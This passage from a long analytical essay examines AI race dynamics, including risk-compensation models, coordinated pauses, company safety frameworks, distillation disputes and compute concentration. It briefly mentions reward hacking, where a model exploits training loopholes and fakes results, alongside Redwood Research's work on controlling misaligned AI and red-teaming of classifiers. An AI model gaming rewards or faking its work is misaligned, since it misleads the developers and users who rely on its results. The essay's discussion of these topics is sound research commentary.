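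### How safer technology can invite more risk

A later model is less encouraging. Modeling Cooperation built an interactive version of it with the political scientist Robert Trager. The group asks readers to imagine that researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it, but that the systems on the market are just as risky several years later.

People take more risks when an activity becomes safer, which is called risk compensation. It offsets some of the benefit of seat belts and bicycle helmets, though usually not all of it. Competing AI companies have a further reason to take more risks when safety research makes their work safer, because a rival that does so may get a better product.

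An example shows when the gain disappears. Suppose a company can build an AI system at one of three performance levels, and nobody knows how to exceed the highest, 140. A safety breakthrough halves the risk at every level, and a later one halves it again.

| Performance | Risk at first | After one breakthrough | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| 120 | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 140 | 20% | 10% | 5% |

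If competition pushes every company to accept a risk of up to 10 per cent, they all start at a performance of 120. After the first breakthrough they could stay at 120 and halve the risk, but they move up to 140 because any company that stays behind will lose customers. This brings the risk back to 10 per cent, so the whole gain in safety has gone into performance. After the second breakthrough they cannot raise performance any further, so the risk falls to 5 per cent.

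Reckless companies that accept a 20 per cent risk are at 140 from the start, so each breakthrough cuts their risk in half. Modeling Cooperation draws the same conclusion from the full model: safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious, since such companies are already getting all the performance they can. If companies are fairly careful, only a large improvement is sure to help. This counts against the claim that careless actors make the research worthless, but only if the careless companies get the improvement. They may leave out the safer method if it is a separate step that slows them down.

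Safety work might also lead researchers to technology that raises the maximum performance, and companies would then use up some of the safety gain again. In some versions of the model, a safety improvement even makes the world more dangerous, but Modeling Cooperation thinks this depends on assumptions that are very unlikely to hold in practice. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) also found that in races between states, risk compensation can weaken or reverse the benefit of safety improvements when the competitors are still holding back from the riskiest technologies.

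Making safety easier always helps in one model and can be useless in the other because the two models describe different improvements. In the calculation with Armstrong's formulas, a precaution that used to slow a team by a full point now slows it by half a point, so a team that drops it gains less speed for the same danger. For example, a company gains little by switching off a monitoring program that slows a model by 1 per cent instead of 10. In the table above, each breakthrough makes fast systems less dangerous, so a company gets more speed for the same danger. A method that halves the chance of disaster in whatever a company builds makes haste less risky. If both models are roughly right, research on precautions that take away little speed is the safer choice for anyone worried about races.

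A competitor's position in the race also affects how much risk it takes. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a state far behind its rival has little reason to gamble, because it would probably lose anyway. A hostile state only slightly behind is more dangerous, because cutting corners might win it the race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its level of safety once, so there is no such runner-up that keeps taking risks as the race goes on. People also seem to take more risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a race chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice.

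### Whether rivals can slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask what would make such an agreement possible.

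In one model, two firms earn more as their technology advances, but each advance carries some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Suppose that another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 3 per cent if its rival stood still, and carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster. The firm would then continue. As the technology advances, the risk grows relative to the gain, and eventually each firm would rather stop, provided that its rival stops too. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past this point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then want to stop as well.

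That reasoning fails if news of a stop travels slowly enough. A firm that stopped alone would lose ground for too long before the other reacted, so both may race until the disaster happens. Every equilibrium also ends in disaster if each firm thinks its rival is quite likely to be the kind that never stops, even if both are in fact sensible. When trust is intermediate, better monitoring can at first do harm, because it makes it easier for each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

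In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know everything about each other's technology, which is the situation that Armstrong and colleagues found dangerous. The helpful information here is a rival's decision to stop, rather than its strength.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that a catastrophe caused by a rival would harm a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

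Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if a firm can convince its rivals that it will go slowly, they should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. A promise that the firm can withdraw whenever a rival gets close is much less convincing, which is relevant to interpreting the changes AI companies have made to their promises.

### Methods that pay for themselves

Safety work often slows development, which is the usual assumption in models of AI races. But the most widely used alignment method made chatbots much better products.

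GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained only to continue text. A user who asked it to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old might get a list of similar requests, because a page that begins with one such request often continues with others. In 2022 Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, versions of GPT-3 they had trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Even for the largest version, the extra training took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3. OpenAI soon made the InstructGPT models the default for its customers.

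Such a method has a negative safety cost, since a developer that leaves it out loses money. Nobody had to persuade OpenAI's competitors to train their chatbots to follow instructions. A criminal building a chatbot would need to train it the same way, for the same reason.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, made a more ambitious version of the argument in 2023. He told people who mainly wanted the United States to build AGI before China that they should want alignment solved even if they didn't care about safety for its own sake. As AI became more powerful, he expected governments, journalists, employees and company boards to react as suddenly as America had to COVID-19, when hardly anyone seemed worried in February 2020 and the country was in lockdown a few weeks later. He thought no company would then be able to release a system that had, say, a 10 per cent chance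 of destroying humanity. Even without such fears, no business would want an AI system that might break the law.

He argued that current alignment methods will not be enough because they rely on people judging what a model does, and nobody can judge 100,000 lines of code too complicated to understand. The first company or country with a convincing solution can therefore deploy its system while the others are stuck. In that case, a developer has to solve alignment to win.

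Some of this has happened. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. That looks very much like a company that cannot deploy its best models until it can make them safe enough. But governments reacted more slowly than Aschenbrenner expected. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that safety discussions had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level" and that policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth.

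His argument also has two gaps. It covers only deployment, but a company can do a great deal with a system before deploying it, including having it write the code for its successor. It also relies on the public demanding to be convinced, which a company can achieve without making the system safe. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might be misaligned, describes this second problem in more detail in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. A developer that shares safety researchers' worries but is in a hurry will pick the methods that reduce risk most for the time and resources they take, while one that acts because regulators, the public or its own staff are complaining will pick whatever satisfies them with the least effort. Redwood warns that such pressure can produce "safety theater".

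The commercial argument covers methods whose success customers can see, such as those that make a model follow instructions or keep it from inventing legal cases. It even covers some work on reward hacking, a fault that alignment researchers take very seriously, in which a model uses loopholes to earn a reward in training without doing the task properly. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the Chinese company Z.ai studied reward hacking and tried to prevent it while training its model GLM-5.3. Z.ai had good business reasons to do so, because a programming assistant that fakes its results is no use to a programmer.

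The argument does not cover the research on rare failures that Guest and colleagues expect the market to neglect. It also does not cover protecting a model's parameters from theft, or waiting months while researchers find out whether a model is dangerous. Customers rarely notice the protection, and the waiting leaves them with a worse product in the meantime.

### Promises that depend on competitors

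Companies' safety frameworks can help show the effects of competition because they state in advance what a company will do when safety becomes expensive. Anthropic published its first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It promised to have stronger safeguards in place if a model had certain dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also committed the company to pause if it could not keep the risk at an acceptable level.

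Anthropic says some of this worked. To meet its standard for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, the company developed classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It switched these safeguards on in May 2025 and says the cost was reasonable. Within a few months of the policy's publication, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies later added their own classifiers against biological weapons. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model predicts something like this, although in this case companies adopted paperwork and cheap precautions, and none slowed down much.

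In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause. One executive told *TIME*, in an interview quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, because models now passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, and longer laboratory studies were still ambiguous when the next model arrived. Second, the political climate was against regulation. Third, some of the stronger measures might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting models from theft, according to which security able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security agencies.

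Competition explains only part of this. A company with no rivals would still not know how to interpret an ambiguous test result, and more money would not immediately secure its computers against the best-equipped spies. These are technical problems, and better methods for testing and securing models would have made the old promises easier to keep.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, puts more weight on the race. If one developer stopped while others went on without strong protection, it reasons, then the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet. The policy now separates what the company will do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix covers highly capable models, by which it means roughly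 those able to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead | To delay until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained |
| Every competitor at that level has strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| One competitor has a better measure that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

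The table has no row for a close race against a careless competitor. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in circumstances the table doesn't cover, but it doesn't promise to. *Racing to the Precipice* predicts the least safety in a close race of this kind, and a promise would be worth the most there. However, the first two promises resemble the behaviour that Fudenberg and Koh think rivals need, because they signal that Anthropic will be cautious if other companies are. This works only if the other companies believe the promises and can check them, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

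OpenAI had already made a similar change. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards on the more protective side. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism, which is understandable because competing companies could each use the other's changes to justify loosening their own requirements. But the conditions do limit how far OpenAI can go without openly abandoning the framework.

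These texts show what companies are prepared to promise, and a company can behave better or worse than its promises. Anthropic removed its duty to pause in February and paused general releases in November. Amodei announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he discusses it among the company's voluntary steps towards the laws he wants. A pause in general release costs revenue, so it is better evidence than a promise. It is still easier to bear than a pause in development, because the company can keep training models and using them itself.

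### What Z.ai did with two weeks

A company that gives its models away cannot enforce safeguards after release, but it may still delay a release to work on them. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the model's parameters for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai wanted the time to test and strengthen its controls, and meanwhile gave only selected security partners access to the model's hacking abilities in controlled environments.

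That is a real precaution from a company that many people would have expected to take none. It also cost very little, because Z.ai could sell access to GLM-5.3 through its own service while it waited, and the publicity about the model's abilities is unlikely to have hurt sales. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further. They require organisations to register to use their models that are best at exploiting flaws, and the requirement has no end date.

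The delay could do little to prevent later misuse, because Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over the model once it had published the parameters. The delay was more useful to defenders, who could use the model to look for flaws and repair them before everyone else had it. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

The same company had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws. On a test of building working attacks, the model scored more than twice as high as its predecessor, a larger jump than Z.ai had intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai took the precaution that was easy and suited its business, but it did not keep the model closed or avoid training it for these abilities, either of which would have prevented them from becoming available to everyone.

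### Calls to slow down, and the people who left

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This is close to what Fudenberg and Koh's firms lack, a way for rivals to slow down and know that the others are doing so too. Building such tools is partly technical work, so here research would make restraint easier rather than being undermined by competition.

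Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Axios reported in December that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call. These statements may be sincere even though the people making them are spending billions on the same race. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm may want rules for everyone because they would relieve the pressure on it to sacrifice safety, yet keep racing until those rules exist. A firm that is ahead may also like rules that keep others out. The statements alone are not enough to tell which motive is behind them.

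The companies soon found a legal obstacle to slowing down together. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, the Associated Press reported, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less, and an agreement to build AI more slowly can look the same. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Altman is right about most safety work, since a company can run more tests or publish a method without its rivals' agreement. The exemption matters for measures that a company will take only if the others do.

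Some employees thought their companies were not doing even what they could do on their own. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10 per cent, but judged current models to be low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his company and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

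Two resignations are weak evidence about how thousands of people work, and those who leave are not a random sample of the staff. But Robinson had an unusually good view of the safety reports. A reply that the company slows down when necessary also leaves open who decides when that is. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the final decision. A safety team in such a company can do excellent research and still be overruled on a release date.

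### What survives pressure

Companies don't need to be asked to use methods that improve their products, whatever their country or attitude to risk. They also use a fair number of methods that bring in no money but cost little. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one. The company had set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 for finding ways past its own biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it pays for finding them. It built an automated system for the job and met the target on 6 October 2026. No law required this, and Anthropic had explicitly declined to make the goal a firm commitment. The company could also reach the goal without holding back a model.

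Under competitive pressure, companies weaken their promises to stop before their other commitments. Anthropic gave up its unconditional pledge, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust in response to careless rivals, and Z.ai limited its delay to two weeks. Protection against the most capable thieves has also weakened. In May 2025, the month it introduced its stronger safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that a few dishonest employees added little to the dangers. That may be correct, but a company under less pressure would have had less reason to revise the standard at that time.

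These cases don't prove that competition caused each decision. Anthropic's pause in November shows that a company can give up sales for safety while its rivals continue. Still, the pattern fits the models reasonably well, and it affects which research is worth doing. A test that gives a clear result in a week is much more likely to be used than one that takes six months. Redwood Research thinks a few people inside AI companies could plausibly account for an important part of the reduction in misalignment risk by implementing techniques that take little effort. They can do this only if someone has already made the techniques that easy to implement.

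## Who can train a frontier model

Alignment methods that companies will adopt under competitive pressure help only if those companies are the ones building the most dangerous systems. The reply in favour of alignment research assumes that they are, because hardly anyone else can afford to train a frontier model. That claim is about money and equipment, so it can be checked, at least roughly.

### What a training run takes

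A developer needs specialised chips, a building that can power and cool them, and people who know how to use them. A data centre that draws one gigawatt typically costs $38 billion to build and equip, and another $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, produces so many of the public figures on this subject that there is often no second estimate to compare them with. OpenAI reported 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) points out that 1.9 gigawatts is enough electricity for about 1.5 million American homes.

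The final training run, which produces the model that a company releases, uses only part of this capacity. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the run's cost by dividing its number of operations by the number that one chip performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rent for a chip.

Training R1, the model with which the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed stock markets in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The kind of chip Denain and Wu assume has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If it runs at a quarter of that speed in practice, it performs 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour, so the training run takes about 4.5 million chip-hours. That costs $9 million at $2 an hour, or just under $5 million with the most favourable values in Denain and Wu's range. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases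 of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives a similar published cost of $5.576 million for the base model and about $294,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed.

Sums like these make it sound as if any rich eccentric could train a frontier model. But the $5.576 million leaves out all the research and experiments that came first, which usually cost far more than the final run. Denain and Wu compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange:

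| Company | Computing for research and development, over a year | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest of the spending went on work such as testing ideas at various scales, generating training data, and training models that were never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they account for a somewhat smaller share of the computation than of the spending. If R1's final run took the same share of DeepSeek's budget as Z.ai's runs took of Z.ai's, the whole programme would have cost about $48 million in computing alone.

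Staff are expensive too. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI put hardware at 47 to 67 per cent of the cost of developing a frontier model, staff at 29 to 49 per cent, and energy at 2 to 6 per cent.

R1 was also unusually cheap. The most expensive training run on record by July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to a chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* based on Epoch AI's database. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Such estimates spread the cost of the hardware over its lifespan and count only the run's share. A company that has to buy the hardware first needs much more money at the start.

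A company's total spending on computing is a better guide to what a newcomer would have to match. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Part of that money pays for answering customers' questions rather than for training, but a developer without customers has to find the money for training elsewhere. No criminal gang has a budget of this size, and spending this much would take up a noticeable share of most governments' budgets.

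### Owning chips and using them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies had just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and their share had been falling.

These figures involve a good deal of inference because there is no public register of AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts mainly from the revenue that chip makers report, estimates how many chips that represents, and divides them among buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. It then converts every chip into "H100 equivalents" by comparing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100. One of Google's newer chips is about 2.3 times as fast by this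 measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100s. Peak speed can be a poor guide to how much useful work a chip does, and a chip may not be switched on until months after it is sold. The Chinese figure also leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Owning chips is different from using them. OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google and Meta, for their part, use many of their chips to choose advertisements and videos, and Google rents out others. Epoch AI's estimates of what five leading developers used in December 2025 are therefore quite different from the ownership figures:

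| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) put OpenAI's share of the world's working AI chips at 10 to 15 per cent. The middle estimates for all five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Between 12 and 16 million were probably running worldwide at the time, depending on how long installation takes, so the five used between 38 and 51 per cent of that total.

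This weakens one version of the claim that only a few actors can build frontier models. Others owned around half of the world's AI computing power and rented some of it out, so a newcomer would not have to build a data centre. The newcomer would still have to pay the rent, and would struggle to hire tens of thousands of chips for months without the owner learning who wanted them.

The spare half may not last. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's was growing threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with a fifth of the world's total and this gap in growth rates held, they would have two fifths after two and a half years and about four fifths after five. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Yearly investment in AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion in 2026, so growth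 at that rate would become very hard to sustain.

### Competing with a tenth of the computing power

A company with less computing power might make up for it by using what it has more cleverly. Anson Ho examines this possibility in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Ho considers three ways to overcome a tenfold disadvantage and asks whether each helps poorer companies more than richer ones, since a method that helps both equally would leave the gap unchanged.

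Ho concludes that companies with more computing power probably innovate faster. Most inventions need testing at scale, which takes chips, and some improvements save more on larger runs. Richer companies can also pay for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Many of the most important advances, including modern language models and the "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering, came from OpenAI and Google. A poorer company could still invent better methods. Scarcity may even help, since a company with few chips has more reason to try risky ideas that save them, and a failed gamble on a small run wastes less computing power. DeepSeek has invented several widely admired techniques.

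The second way is to copy. Just knowing that something works saves a great deal of searching. Academics came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, with little public information about how it worked. Their version scored 80.3 per cent on one accuracy measure, against AlphaFold 2's 90.2. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies released their own within months, some using several times less training computation.

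Ho still doubts that copying can close a tenfold gap. A copied method needs a new training run, which might take three months, and the leader also makes progress in that time. The leader can copy ideas too, particularly when the poorer companies publish theirs. Denain and Wu's spending figures allow a rough test, though three companies are too few to settle the question. A company that can copy what works should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its budget on final training runs. MiniMax seems to fit, at 22.6 per cent, but Z.ai spends nearly the same share as OpenAI. Excluding video models from the final runs lowers MiniMax's share to about 12 per cent, though that calculation still counts the research on them in total spending.

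Distillation, the third way, is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho finds it the most promising of the three. DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller models and tested them on problems from an American mathematics competition (AIME) and on graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

| Model | Parameters in use at a time | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
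| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Small student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Tiny student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The larger students learned a great deal from only about 4 billion tokens of R1's output. Ordinary training would have needed several times as much computation to match them on some tests, and more than a hundred times as much on one set of mathematics problems. Ho does not trust the larger figure, because a student can do well on the skills it was taught and worse on everything else. He tentatively estimates that the method reduces computation severalfold across a broad range of abilities. Small students also lose much of what the teacher could do, as the table shows, and learning to reason well in many settings usually takes large-scale trial and error, which a developer has to fund itself.

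A company that relies on distillation also needs a stronger model to learn from. The owner of that model can keep it private or sell it only to selected customers.

Ho concludes that companies with a tenth of the computing power "probably can't fully make up" for the shortfall at the frontier, though a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change that. He thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is much less sure about what happens later. Companies with more chips can also run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research, so the gap in ability might widen even if the gap in chips does not.

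### The accusations over Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax collected over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. Anthropic says it identified the companies through internet addresses and other technical records. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

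If each exchange averaged about 10,000 tokens, as Ho assumes, MiniMax collected about 130 billion tokens, far more than R1's students needed, and Moonshot collected 34 billion. DeepSeek collected only 1.5 billion, too little to explain much of its success. But later in the year, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger campaigns, with over 12.1 million exchanges by DeepSeek in two weeks of July and, between May and July, over 23 million by Moonshot and over 151 million by Alibaba.

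None of the three companies had responded publicly to the February accusation when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. The best-known reply came in July, after a White House adviser accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make its new model, Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, answered sarcastically that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his post and outside experts who called the accusations political and pointed to the lack of evidence. Xian's timeline is a good argument against the claim about Fable, but it does not address distillation from older Claude models, which were the main target of the campaigns Anthropic describes.

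China's Ministry of Commerce also said that the accusations against Chinese companies lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). When US agencies repeated the accusations in September, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

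Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's records, and the company has an interest in the matter because it competes with these developers and supports the US export controls on chips. It argues that distillation makes the controls look less effective than they are. I doubt it invented millions of exchanges, but the counts don't measure how much those exchanges improved the Chinese models.

### Kimi K3 as a test

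Kimi K3 came out three months after Ho's analysis, from a company with roughly 300 employees. Days before its release, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese developers were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". According to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, early assessments put K3 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought the results "impossible to explain through distillation alone".

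Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, had already given another explanation. In remarks quoted in Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), she said the company could not simply buy more computing power, which "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency". That probably explains a good deal, but K3 was also a very big model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. It cost nearly as much per task as GPT-5.6 Sol. *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* argues that distillation explains some of K3's ability but nowhere near all of it, that a model of this size should be about this good, and that Moonshot will need a while before it can make another such jump. A preliminary calculation put K3's score on Epoch AI's general index of ability exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

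So K3 is compatible with Ho's conclusion, since it came close to the frontier without reaching it. It fits much less well with the idea that a developer with far fewer chips must stay far behind. The hope that the few leading developers will handle the danger leaves out several Chinese companies just behind them.

### Why the frontier gets dearer and yesterday's frontier gets cheaper

The cost of reaching a *fixed* level of ability falls quickly because researchers find methods that need fewer operations for the same result, and better chips make each operation cheaper. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Epoch AI estimates that improvements in chips provide about 30 per cent more computation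 per dollar each year.

Halving every eight months means dividing the computation by 2.8 each year. Cheaper chips divide the cost by another 1.3, so together they divide it by about 3.7. Suppose that a training run costs $100 million today, and that the cost of the leading run doubles every year, which is roughly what a tenfold rise since GPT-4 implies:

| Years from now | Cost of matching today's model | Range | Cost of that year's leading model |
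|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | – | $100 million |
| 1 | $27 million | $15–42 million | $200 million |
| 2 | $7.4 million | $2.1–18 million | $400 million |
| 3 | $2 million | $0.3–7.7 million | $800 million |

The cost of matching an existing model falls while the cost of training a frontier model rises, because the leading developers use the same improvements as everyone else. A method that lets a $27 million run match last year's $100 million model also lets a $200 million run produce a far more powerful model than last year's money could buy. The leaders put their savings into more powerful models and increase their budgets as well.

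The same figures give a rough estimate of how far a poorer company would lag. The leaders' spending doubles each year, and each dollar buys 3.7 times as much training as the year before, so the amount of training they can buy grows about 7.4-fold a year. A rival that always has a tenth of their budget reaches any given level about 14 months after them (log 10 ÷ log 7.4 = 1.15 years), or between 11 and 18 months over the range of estimates. If distillation cut the effective gap from tenfold to 2.5-fold, the delay would be five or six months. In either case, the delay stays constant as long as the ratio between the budgets does.

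This rough sketch assumes that a poorer company learns every new method immediately, which Ho doubts, and that methods help small runs as much as large ones. It also leaves out experiments, although copying an old model takes fewer of them. The rate of improvement may well have changed since 2023.

### More chips from elsewhere

More chips for the followers could end the concentration at the frontier, but cheaper methods don't if everyone gets them. At the end of 2025 China had 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, about a million H100 equivalents, which was less than OpenAI alone used. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, but partly because official sales of Nvidia chips had stopped. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of the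 capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. China could eventually close this gap by making more and better chips, and a determined government could speed this up. Ho's two or three years are a guess at how long any such effort would take to make much difference.

Smuggling works faster but on a smaller scale. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024. To own as much computing power as Google did at the end of 2025, Chinese companies would have needed about 4 million more H100 equivalents, roughly forty times that estimate.

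Renting chips looks more important. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says that Chinese companies can easily rent chips outside China, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reached the top without owning many chips. But China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would need money from investors or the state to rent on the same scale.

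None of this lets criminals or lone hackers train a frontier model. They do benefit as older abilities become cheaper to reproduce, which makes AI different from Bostrom's real nuclear bomb, whose ingredients have stayed scarce for eighty years. If a fixed level of ability is enough to cause a catastrophe, the concentration of chips gives the world a limited time to prepare before many others can train a system at that level. If a system is dangerous because it outclasses everything defenders have, the danger stays with the few developers who can pay for the frontier, and whether they know how to control what they build matters for much longer.

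## How soon others gain the same capabilities

How long the leading developers keep a dangerous capability to themselves depends on the lag between its appearance in the best closed models and its appearance in open-weight or rival models. Rough estimates based on training budgets suggest that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' money would be five to 18 months behind. Tests of real models mostly show shorter lags, between two and ten months, but the result varies a lot with the test.

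### How to measure a lag

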